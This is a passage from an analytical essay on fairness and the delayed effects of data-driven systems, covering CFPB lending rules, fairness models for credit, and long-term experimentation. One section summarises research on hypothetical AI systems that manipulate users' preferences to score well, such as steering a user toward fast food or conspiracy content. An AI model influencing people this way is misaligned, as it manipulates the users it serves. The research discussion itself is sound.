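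In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing the regulation's effects test. It received about 64,500 comments and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. The 1977 version of the regulation relied on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as the lender's motives.

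The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The lender can now keep its first model without having to justify the gap under the regulation, provided it did not intend to discriminate.

This could change again, because two lawsuits are challenging the rule. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, fair housing groups and two companies filed the first in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second lawsuit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that these plaintiffs also dispute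 whether the agency's acting director had the authority to issue the rule. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that in November the agency asked the judge in the first case to uphold the rule, arguing that the challengers mostly just disagree with the policy.

Even if the challengers win, applicants whom the first model rejected in the meantime may get nothing. The Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* concludes that a revived effects test would probably apply only to future conduct.

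The answer would also differ if the lender offered mortgages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, and a regulation under the credit Act cannot overturn that decision. So the same bank could have to justify a gap in its home loans but not in its business loans.

European Union law calls the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. A 2000 directive prohibits neutral practices that put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In 2015 the EU's highest court considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read. The company said it wanted to stop tampering. The court accepted that aim but required the Bulgarian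 courts to examine whether the company could have achieved it in a less harmful way.

A European lender would face much the same question about its first model as an American lender did until July 2026. In practice, an applicant in Europe may struggle to prove that a gap exists, because many countries there collect little data on ethnicity.

The applicants and the profits did not change on 21 July 2026. A lender that considers only what the law requires will get different answers in different years, and it will not learn from them which model treats people better.

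### When the past supplies the data

The credit Act's history also shows how quickly norms can change. In 1974 it banned discrimination only by sex or marital status. Two years later, Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. Before the Act, American lenders commonly discounted a wife's income or asked for her husband's signature. A model trained on those decisions would have learned to do the same and would have predicted the lenders' choices very well.

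In a conversation in Communications of the ACM, Spector warns that "the past may imprison the future". His co-author Wiggins recommends monitoring a system after launch, since nobody can foresee every way it might fail. Monitoring only helps if someone also reviews the system's objective. A check on accuracy alone would have missed the problem with the health software.

Written rules also go out of date. Nguyen cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues that mechanical rules work well only while circumstances stay fairly stable. People who apply a rule with discretion can adjust it as they go, but a formula stays the same until somebody edits it.

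### When the system changes what people want

Choosing an objective is harder when the system itself changes people's values than when they change for unrelated reasons, because the system may then create the preferences by which people judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food.

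The assistant could obey either Alice, or it could avoid the conflict. If its objective is her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. The final Alice would be sincerely happy with the result, although it would have horrified the first Alice.

In a second example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. Suppose the objective is the sum of Bob's ratings, each given when he sees the recommendation. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, so showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than leaving him alone, even though all his ratings are honest.

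Using only a person's original preferences also has problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he likes, it will keep showing them to him and try to revive his interest if it fades. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it even after he finds that he hates it and gives up the ambition.

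They compare eight possible objectives in all:

| Preferences that count | Argument for them | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system can gain by changing them, as with Bob |
| Those held at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even more easily |
| Those held at the start | The system should have no reason to change them | They can trap a person in old views or serve an abandoned ambition |
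| Those the person would have developed without the system | People change anyway | The system cannot help people do better than that, and may still influence them harmfully |
| Those held at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Nobody gets manipulated | Often the system can do nothing useful |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Later gains from influence do not count | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
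| One set chosen as correct | A good choice would give good results | Someone has to make that choice |
| All that the person could come to hold | The system acts only if none of them would favour inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Informed preferences, meaning those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, belong in the row about a correct set. They are attractive because they explain the problem with Bob's new tastes, which is that they depend on false beliefs. They are less helpful in Alice's case, because she could know exactly what fast food does to her arteries and still decide that she would rather enjoy her lunch. Someone would have to decide whether that was a considered judgement or a lapse, and the assistant's designers are not obviously the right people.

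This cannot be decided from the mathematics either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story while keeping every number the same can make the influence seem desirable. The scores could be identical if Bob were a smoker who resents advice about quitting but is grateful for it a year later. The two stories differ in how the change comes about and whether Bob can recognise and resist the influence, and none of the eight objectives measures these differences directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people express preferences about how their own preferences change, as Alice did when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests.

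Their examples show that such influence can arise even if the designer cares only about the user. A company that also profits from the user's new tastes has less reason to prevent it. The examples are deliberately simple and involve no real users, so they do not show how often such influence happens.

### Does variation mean that no objective is better than another?

The fact that objectives differ with circumstances does not show that none is better than another. A hide covered more acres on poor soil because the standard, enough land for a family, stayed the same.

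Disagreement about values gives it more support, but not enough. The philosopher James Rachels observed that some societies have believed the earth is flat, and nobody infers from this that the earth has no shape. Many apparent differences in values are also really differences in belief. Two cities may want equally safe streets but argue about speed limits because they disagree about what causes accidents. In such cases, evidence can show that one side's objective is worse by its own standards.

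Relativists have a better argument than the fact that people disagree. Gilbert Harman compared right and wrong to motion. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the station but not relative to her seat, and there is no further fact about whether she is "really" moving. Harman thought that, likewise, an act can be wrong only relative to some moral framework. This would explain why some disagreements persist even when everyone has the facts. Respondents in the Eastern and Southern clusters might know everything about road accidents and still give different weight to youth, and it is hard to say what discovery would prove either group wrong.

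But accepting Harman's view would not make all objectives equally valid. Most of the failures described so far were failures by the standards of the people involved. A programme for the sickest patients does badly at its own aim if it selects the most expensive ones, and a relativist can say so. Relativism also does not require outsiders to leave local practices alone, because a duty of tolerance would hold only within frameworks that include it.

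Alternatively, people may share some principles and apply them differently. The Moral Machine gives this view modest support, because respondents across the world wanted to save more lives and to put humans before animals. Contextual integrity likewise combines a general principle with norms that vary by context. This view also makes sense of reform. When Congress extended the credit Act to race, it could claim to be applying a principle of fair treatment more fully, rather than just replacing one custom with another.

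People may agree on shared principles only while the principles stay vague. The executive order against disparate-impact liability is titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The groups now suing over the resulting rule say it undermines equal access to credit. Both sides appeal to equality but disagree about whether a lender should have to explain why its model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another.

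## Why are delayed consequences hard to predict?

Suppose the lender that approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants decides to close the gap by lending to more Black applicants. Whether this helps them depends on whether they can repay. Borrowers who repay end up with a better credit record and perhaps a bigger business, while those who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

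Lending creates a feedback loop because current loans affect future applicants. A feedback loop can also change only the data. For example, if police patrol a neighbourhood more heavily because of its recorded crime, they may record more crime there even if no more crime occurs. In both cases, records collected under the old policy are a poor basis for predicting the effects of a new one.

### How a loan can lower a credit score

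Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of this loop changes the average credit score of each of two groups. The groups have different distributions of scores, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A bank sets a threshold for each group and lends to everyone above it. A borrower's score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after a default. People who are refused a loan keep the same score.

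In the paper's main example, repaying a loan raises an applicant's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For an applicant who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150, which is positive only when *p* is above 2/3. The small-business lender gains 100 from a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default, so it breaks even when *p* is 0.8. Loans to applicants between 2/3 and 0.8 would therefore raise their scores on average but lose the lender money. Below 2/3, the applicant loses points and the lender loses money on average.

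For example, take a group with five equal parts, whose members repay with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The lender starts with the safest applicants and works down:

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Lowest repayment probability accepted | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit per group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +12 | 0 |
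| 60% | 0.6 | +9 | −20 |
| 80% | 0.5 | +1.5 | −50 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −10.5 | −90 |

Plotting the third column against the first gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. A policy causes improvement where the curve is above zero, stagnation where it is at zero, and decline where it is below zero. The curve rises as long as the next person accepted has a better than 2/3 chance of repaying, then falls.

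The people whom the lender adds past the 2/3 mark lose on average, but safer borrowers' gains outweigh these losses until the lender accepts about 82% of the group. At acceptance rates between 50% and 82%, the group as a whole does better than it would with no loans but worse than it would under a lender that cared only about profit.

Suppose the lender accepts 85% of a larger, richer group, and a fairness rule requires it to accept the same share of the poorer group. If the poorer group is small enough, the lender loses the least profit by keeping the richer group's acceptance rate nearly unchanged and raising the poorer group's rate to match. At 85%, the poorer group's average score falls by 1.5 points, whereas it would have risen by 10.5 if the lender had just maximised profit. In this model, maximising profit alone never lowers the average score as long as the ratio of the loss from default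 to the gain from repayment is higher for the lender than for the borrower. Here that ratio is four for the lender and two for the borrower.

Another fairness rule requires the bank to accept the same share of the people who would repay in each group. This can avoid the decline, but no ranking of the rules holds in every setting. Liu and colleagues found cases where this rule does worse than equal acceptance rates, and cases where it makes the bank lend less to the poorer group than it would if it only maximized profit.

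"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applied its model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal acceptance rates for Black and white applicants lowered the average score of Black borrowers when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned from repayment, but not when it lost ten times as much. At the higher loss, the bank breaks even only if the probability of repayment is about 0.91, so it lends to fewer people of either race, and the shared acceptance rate stays below the level that would lower Black borrowers' average score. Even a regulator who knew everything about the applicants could not have predicted the result without knowing the bank's costs.

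Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the fairness rule and choosing the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the table, a lender willing to give up 10 in profit per group member would stop at 40%. This approach works only if the bank has a good estimate of how loans change scores. Liu and colleagues also note that if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, it lends too little to begin with, so the usual fairness rules are more likely to help.

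### When a fairer policy also costs the lender less

Feedback can also make fairness cost the lender less than it appears to on old data. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start from a set of lending policies that are all Pareto-optimal on old data, so each fairer policy costs the lender more. Each policy minimises a weighted sum of unfairness and the lender's losses, with a fairness weight between 0 and 1 setting how much unfairness counts relative to losses. They then let each policy change the population and compare the policies again, each on the population that results from it.

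Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying a loan and, based on old data, the lender's expected profit is zero. If he repays, his chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, which raises the expected profit on that loan to 50. If he defaults, the lender refuses him next time. Lending to him now therefore adds an expected 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the next round's profit, while refusing him adds nothing. The old data leave out this gain, so a policy that accepts more people like him can end up earning the lender more than one that looked more profitable on those data.

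The conditions depend on the definition of fairness. One version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, judges a policy by the worst-off group. Giving this kind of fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Under this version, a policy that gives fairness little or no weight does worse than some fairer policy whenever accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a better state for the lender than refusing them. An egalitarian version measures the gap between groups, which the lender can also shrink by refusing more people from the better-off group. For the same result, the lender's gain on one group must also exceed its loss on the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

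Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same 2003 scores, assuming that a default lowers an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowers it by 50. When repayment raised the score by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, every Rawlsian policy with a fairness weight below about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively was worse than some fairer policy. With the 75-point gain, the better policy lowered the threshold for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to 580 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged. Under the egalitarian version, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because white applicants made up 88% of the population and turning more of them away cost the lender more than it gained from Black applicants.

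These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because extra lending can help both sides between 2/3 and the lender's break-even point, while the harm Liu and colleagues warned about comes from lending well below 2/3. But the comparison covers only the later population. It does not subtract the lender's first-round losses on applicants below the break-even point, so a real lender would need to check that the later gains cover those losses.

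A lender's gain also does not mean that its applicants are better off. Suppose the lender judges itself by the share of its decisions that turn out right. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whether it lends or refuses. If it lends and he defaults, his chance of repaying another loan might drop to 10%. Refusing him would then be right 90% of the time, so the default that hurts his credit also makes the lender more accurate. Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where repayment never raised scores. The lender's accuracy, but not its profit, improved as Black applicants became less likely to repay.

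### Many rounds of lending

Both models cover a single round of changes, but a bank lends for decades. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) compares one round with many. It defines a policy as fair if the gap between the groups' average scores afterwards is below a set limit. The price of fairness is the largest share of profit that a lender can lose by obeying this limit.

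Over one round of lending, a limit on the gap between two groups' average credit scores can eliminate nearly all of the lender's profit, even when the groups are nearly identical. Suppose everyone has a score of 500 and is too risky for a loan, except for 1% of one group, who have a score of 800 and nearly always repay. The average gap is 3 points. Lending to the 1% provides all the lender's profit, but it raises their scores further and widens the gap to almost 3.75 points. If the limit is 3 points, the lender can't lend to them and loses that profit.

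Jabbari and Wang show that the cost to a lender of accepting everyone whose score should rise on average can become small over many rounds. The lender initially loses money on applicants with scores between 2/3 and 0.8, but their scores drift upwards until they reach the top of the scale, where they are as profitable as anyone else. If the lender can afford the early losses, these later profits help offset them.

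The proof needs strong assumptions. One version requires that everyone who gets a loan be very unlikely to default, and that each repayment cut the chance of default by at least two thirds. Applicants whose chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8 default at least a fifth of the time, so they do not meet the first condition. Another version drops these conditions but assumes the lender can observe each person many times before their score changes. With score changes of +75 and −150 over 100 rounds, the formula requires thousands of loans per person in every round.

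Jabbari and Wang's simulation is more encouraging. They simulated a million people for 100 rounds. Although the simulation did not meet all the conditions of the proof, the investment policy still earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit, and it also narrowed the gap.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcomes or data it was meant to predict. In ordinary machine learning, the goal is to find the model θ with the lowest average error on data from a fixed distribution *D*. In performative prediction, the distribution is *D*(θ) because it depends on which model people use. Nobody can observe *D*(θ) before deploying θ.

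A clinic's published forecast of tomorrow's visitors can change how many people come. Suppose 100 people would come without a forecast, but one person stays at home for every two visitors forecast. If the clinic forecasts 100, only 50 people come. It lowers the next forecast to 50, and 75 people come. If it keeps setting each forecast to the last attendance figure, the forecasts settle at about 67, which is accurate because it accounts for the forecast's own effect. But if more than one person stayed at home for every visitor forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last and the forecasts would never settle.

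Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people react weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. A stable model can still be a poor one. If the lender refuses everyone below 0.8 and refusals leave scores unchanged, those applicants return the next year with the same scores and are refused again. New data will keep confirming the rule, even if a lower threshold would have produced more good borrowers. The lender also never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

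Refusals can also change who applies. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates lending to people who apply less often when they see their group refused. When the lender aimed for equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Someone who compared approval rates only among those still applying could miss this entirely. When the lender aimed for equal wealth instead, one version of the policy closed the wealth gap and kept two thirds of the maximum profit. However, borrowers in this simulation lose no wealth when they default, so lending cannot do the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues found.

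Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unpredictable. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups who compete for scarce college places over many generations. The college treats the groups equally and takes the best-qualified candidates first, and attending makes a person's successors more likely to qualify. Luck alone will sometimes put one group ahead, especially when the groups are small. Such gaps fade and reappear, and they last longer when attending college helps successors more. But if the leading group gains even a slight extra advantage, perhaps because its members help each other, the gap can become permanent. Someone who understood this system perfectly could predict a lasting gap without knowing which group would benefit.

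### How much real data the lending models use

These are all models, and none of them followed actual borrowers to see how a change in lending policy affected their lives.

| Model | Real data | Main assumptions about later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | US credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates by race | Repayment +75, default −150, refusal 0 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | The same scores | Default −150, refusal −50, several values for repayment |
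| Jabbari and Wang | The same scores, for one round only | The many-round simulation uses invented scores |
| Palit and colleagues | A 1996 dataset on people's incomes | Borrowers gain if they repay and lose no wealth if they default |

The 2003 records show who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months, but not how the same person's score would have changed with and without a loan. The researchers had to assume that difference, which determines whether lending helps. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of the assumed 150, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying.

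Better data are scarce, according to Palit and colleagues, because credit datasets are usually snapshots taken under a single lending rule, so they contain no evidence about how people respond to a different one. A lender could try several rules on real applicants, but measuring long-term harm to a group would mean using rules it expected to be harmful.

The models still help show which facts matter. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, recommend that anyone who intervenes to promote fairness state their ethical goal, how they will measure it, and what later effects they expect. If a bank had to write down its guess about the effect of a default, others could at least check it.

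### Predicting how one life will turn out

Delayed consequences can be hard to predict even without feedback. Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which predictions could not affect the outcomes, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

The competition used a study that followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. For each of 4,242 families, entrants had nearly 13,000 variables covering the child's birth to age nine. Researchers had already collected the data for age fifteen, but they gave entrants the results for only half of the families. For the other half, entrants had to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the household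 had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

The organisers scored the 160 teams with a version of R², which is 0 for guessing the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

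The organisers also built a simple baseline with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries could use thousands of variables and complex machine learning methods, but they predicted only slightly better than the baseline. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so choosing differently among the entries would not have helped much.

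In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and divided the prediction error into two parts. The first part comes from learning on too few examples, since 13,000 variables can combine in far more ways than appear among a few thousand families. More families or better algorithms could reduce it. The second would remain even for the best possible algorithm using the same variables. For example, a parent may die after the last survey, the survey may not have asked about a helpful relative, or a question may measure family conflict only crudely.

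The competition took place in 2017, and machine learning has improved greatly since then. A newer method might predict more accurately from the same data, but it could not account for an event that happened after the last interview. The interviews do not show how large each part of the error is, so it is unclear how much the scores could improve.

Some delayed effects can be predicted for a group even when they cannot be predicted for each person in it. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and a lender mostly needs the right repayment rate for people with similar scores. An experiment can show that a policy raises grades on average even if nobody can say which pupils will benefit. The Challenge is stronger evidence against systems meant to predict what a particular nine-year-old will need at fifteen than against group predictions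 like these. Its results also suggest comparing any system for predicting individual outcomes with a four-variable baseline before paying for thousands of variables.

### Too early to know or too late to change

If nobody can predict an effect, one option is to wait and see. David Collingridge described the problem with waiting, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

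In the first month of a new social media feed, the company can replace the ranking formula without upsetting many people, but it has no evidence about how the formula will affect teenagers' sleep or local newspapers. Ten years later it may have that evidence, but by then publishers have hired staff to write for the formula, advertisers have signed contracts based on its audience, and investors expect the revenue. The code itself may still be easy to edit (X changed its weights several times in 2026), but everything people have built around it is now hard to change.

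Collingridge's dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because people sometimes know about harms early. American scientists warned about the dangers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began to sell it, and the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Change was still fairly easy when the scientists gave these warnings, but the companies that profited from lead disputed them. Blaming the dilemma for every late discovery of harm would excuse people who had good reason to worry and chose not to investigate.

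Collingridge advised people to stop relying on forecasts and keep their decisions easy to correct. This means preferring technologies that are easy to change, watching for mistakes and avoiding commitments that make mistakes hard to admit. The lender could try a lower threshold in one branch before using it everywhere, and Boston could have moved the start times of a few schools before changing 105 of them.

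A one-year trial in one branch cannot measure what happens to borrowers over ten years, and some effects appear only at scale. Applicants with a gap in their work history can apply elsewhere if one employer rejects them, but they may find no work at all if every employer uses the same software. Keeping options open also harms some applicants in other branches, because those who would have benefited from a lower threshold go without a loan while the lender waits for results.

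### Effects that nobody can foresee

The effects of a decision continue after even a perfect trial would have ended. The philosopher James Lenman used this fact to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), he imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the bandit's mercy may have been a catastrophe if judged by its total consequences, though he could not have known this.

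Most actions have such effects, because small changes in timing alter which people come to exist. If the lender approves a loan at ten o'clock instead of five past, the borrower may drive home at a different time and delay other drivers. Some of those drivers will conceive slightly later than they would have, and so have different children. Those children's descendants will affect the world for as long as there are people. Lenman concludes that we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences, and so are clueless about which action has the best consequences overall.

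The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out when we compare the expected values of actions. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The five-minute delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not delaying, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so. The possibility therefore affects the expected value of both options equally, and the decision can rest on the effects that people can foresee.

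Unforeseeable effects can cancel out in expectation and still outweigh an action's foreseeable benefit. Suppose that benefit is 1, and the unforeseeable effects are equally likely to be good or bad, with a typical size of 1,000. If they follow a bell curve, the action has about a 50.04% chance of making the world better overall. The reply that these effects cancel in expectation shows that the action is a reasonable bet, which is enough for a theory about how to choose but not for one that judges actions by their actual results.

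Lenman also doubts that ignorance justifies equal probabilities, because the probabilities can depend on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour might give red a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one third if they are "red", "blue" and "green". In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends a limited version of the reply. She argues that it is reasonable to treat two actions alike when the reasons for expecting a distant effect from one apply in exactly the same way to the other, as in the case of helping an old lady across the road.

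Greaves thinks the reply fails when there are real reasons to expect long-term effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them, a situation she calls complex cluelessness. One of her examples is giving money to prevent deaths from malaria. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, which could be good or bad for prosperity and the environment. These are specific arguments about what the donation tends to cause, so nobody can assume that they balance.

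Many decisions about data-driven systems have a small foreseeable benefit and a much larger long-term effect that could be good or bad. A platform that shows people more political news might help them hold governments to account for decades, or it might make them distrust each other for just as long. If the foreseeable benefit is 10 and the long-term effect is either +1,000 or −1,000, the expected value is 10 when the good effect has a probability of 50%, and −10 when that probability is 49%. The decision therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, which no existing evidence could resolve.

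A discount factor would make the distant effect smaller, but choosing one is a separate ethical question. Greaves discusses another approach, which is to allow a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the probability of the good effect could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the expected value ranges from −190 to +210. Showing more political news is then better on some reasonable estimates and worse on others. Doubling the foreseeable benefit to 20 would only shift the range to −180 to +220, so even a clear improvement in the effects the platform can measure would not determine which choice is better.

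## How are delayed consequences measured, and how well?

People can measure effects that appear within months or a few years, but no experiment can settle what political news does to a country over several decades. Companies usually start with an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get a changed product and others keep the old one. Because users are assigned by chance, a large difference between the groups should come from the change.

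*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and several universities. It reports that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, and that a typical test lasts three days to three months. The platforms care more about results over a quarter or a year, so they have to extrapolate from the tests.

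### Why a short test can mislead

Some effects shrink as novelty wears off. When Pinterest added notification badges, its number of daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. Workshop participants said that a change to a social media ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a share of 1 − 0.5<sup>*t*</sup> has appeared after *t* months, so a one-week test would capture about 15% of the effect and a three-month test about 88%.

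People who drop out of a test can distort its results. Suppose 80 of a feed's 100 users spend 60 minutes a day on it and the other 20 spend 10 minutes, for an average of 50. A new ranking drives away the 20 light users and changes nothing else. The average among those who remain rises to 60 minutes, although total daily use has fallen from 5,000 minutes to 4,800. The company can avoid this mistake by averaging over everyone originally in the group, including those who left. It is harder to account for people who never entered the test. A one-week test includes nearly all heavy users but misses anyone who did not open the app that week.

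A change can also affect people outside the group that gets it. If users with a new feed send more posts to friends who have the old one, both groups change, and the difference between them understates the effect. Some reactions happen only after a full launch. Artists will not write different songs because a streaming service tries a new ranking on 1% of its listeners, but they might if every listener had it.

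Finally, many important effects are small, so detecting them takes many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people, where *p* is the share with the outcome. If 95% of subscribers renew each month and a change would raise that to 95.1%, the company needs about 760,000 people in each group. Halving the difference quadruples the number needed. Jannach notes that Netflix had similar trouble tracing retention to its recommender, since most subscribers stay anyway.

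### Holdouts and post-periods

One remedy is to keep the test going with a holdout, a small group of users who do not get a change after the company launches it to everyone else. Facebook, for example, has shown no ads to 0.5% of its users since 2013.

In another holdout, Facebook switched off parts of its ranking formula that push down low-quality posts, including clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads. After a month, users in the holdout were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, Sigerson and colleagues report. From a one-month test, Facebook would have concluded that its quality rules reduced activity.

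Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old version of the product, and the people in them may get worse service, so companies tend to reserve them for big changes. Companies also often keep adding features for other users during the holdout, so the final difference reflects all of these changes, not just the one being studied.

Even a clean long test can mix up two effects, as Google found when it studied ads on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether people who see more ads learn to ignore them. A group with more ads clicks differently partly because its pages are different and partly because of what its members have learned. The effect of the pages is usually larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other software updates, so it can hide the learning. The Google researchers separated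 the two in three steps:

1. Before the test, both groups see the same number of ads, which confirms that they behave alike.
2. For several months, one group sees more ads than the other.
3. In a "post-period", both groups see the same number again. Their pages are now alike, so any difference in how often they click comes from what people learned in step 2.

Suppose the control group sees three ads per page and clicks on 2% of them, or 6 clicks per 100 pages. The other group sees four ads per page and at first clicks on 1.8% of them, or 7.2 clicks per 100 pages. A short test would show a 20% gain. In the post-period both groups see three ads, but people who used to see four click on only 1.6% of them, a fifth less than the control group's 2%. If they are also a fifth less likely to click on pages with four ads, the 7.2 clicks will have fallen to about 5.8, fewer than the 6 Google would have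 had without the extra ad.

The drawback is that this method gives no results until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a second group, redrawn every day from people who normally saw the standard pages, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of page, so comparing them showed how users were learning while the treatment was still running. Google tracked ten changes to the ads system this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at about the same rate.

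The abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a related conference paper, attributes the learning to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked. Relevant ads that led to good pages made people more willing to click, and poor ones made them less willing. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

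Google identified people by cookies, small files that many users delete, so the long-term groups over-represented people who keep them. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt this bias explains their results, because ad quality predicted the changes and stronger treatments had larger effects. Each study took about three months, so even Google had very few data points. Tests on users also could not show how advertisers would respond.

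### Estimating an outcome that nobody has seen yet

A holdout is too slow if the outcome is a pupil's lifetime earnings. Researchers then use a surrogate, a short-term measurement from which they estimate an effect on a long-term outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a good surrogate should meet. Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the long-term outcome. Among people with the same *S*, those who got the treatment and those who did not should have the same distribution of *Y*:

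*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*

Suppose a school reduces its class sizes and uses test scores as a surrogate for earnings. If small classes raise earnings only by raising scores, two pupils with the same score should expect to earn the same, whichever class they were in. If small classes also teach patience, which the tests don't measure, pupils from those classes will earn more than their scores predict, and the scores are not a valid surrogate.

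Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, try to reduce this problem by combining several surrogates. Their method uses two datasets. In an experiment, researchers know who got the treatment and what happened to the surrogates, but not the long-term outcome. In a second set of records, they know the surrogates and the outcome but not the treatment. They use the second dataset to predict the outcome from the surrogates and from people's characteristics before the treatment, *X*. This prediction is the surrogate index:

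*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. In a randomised trial, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

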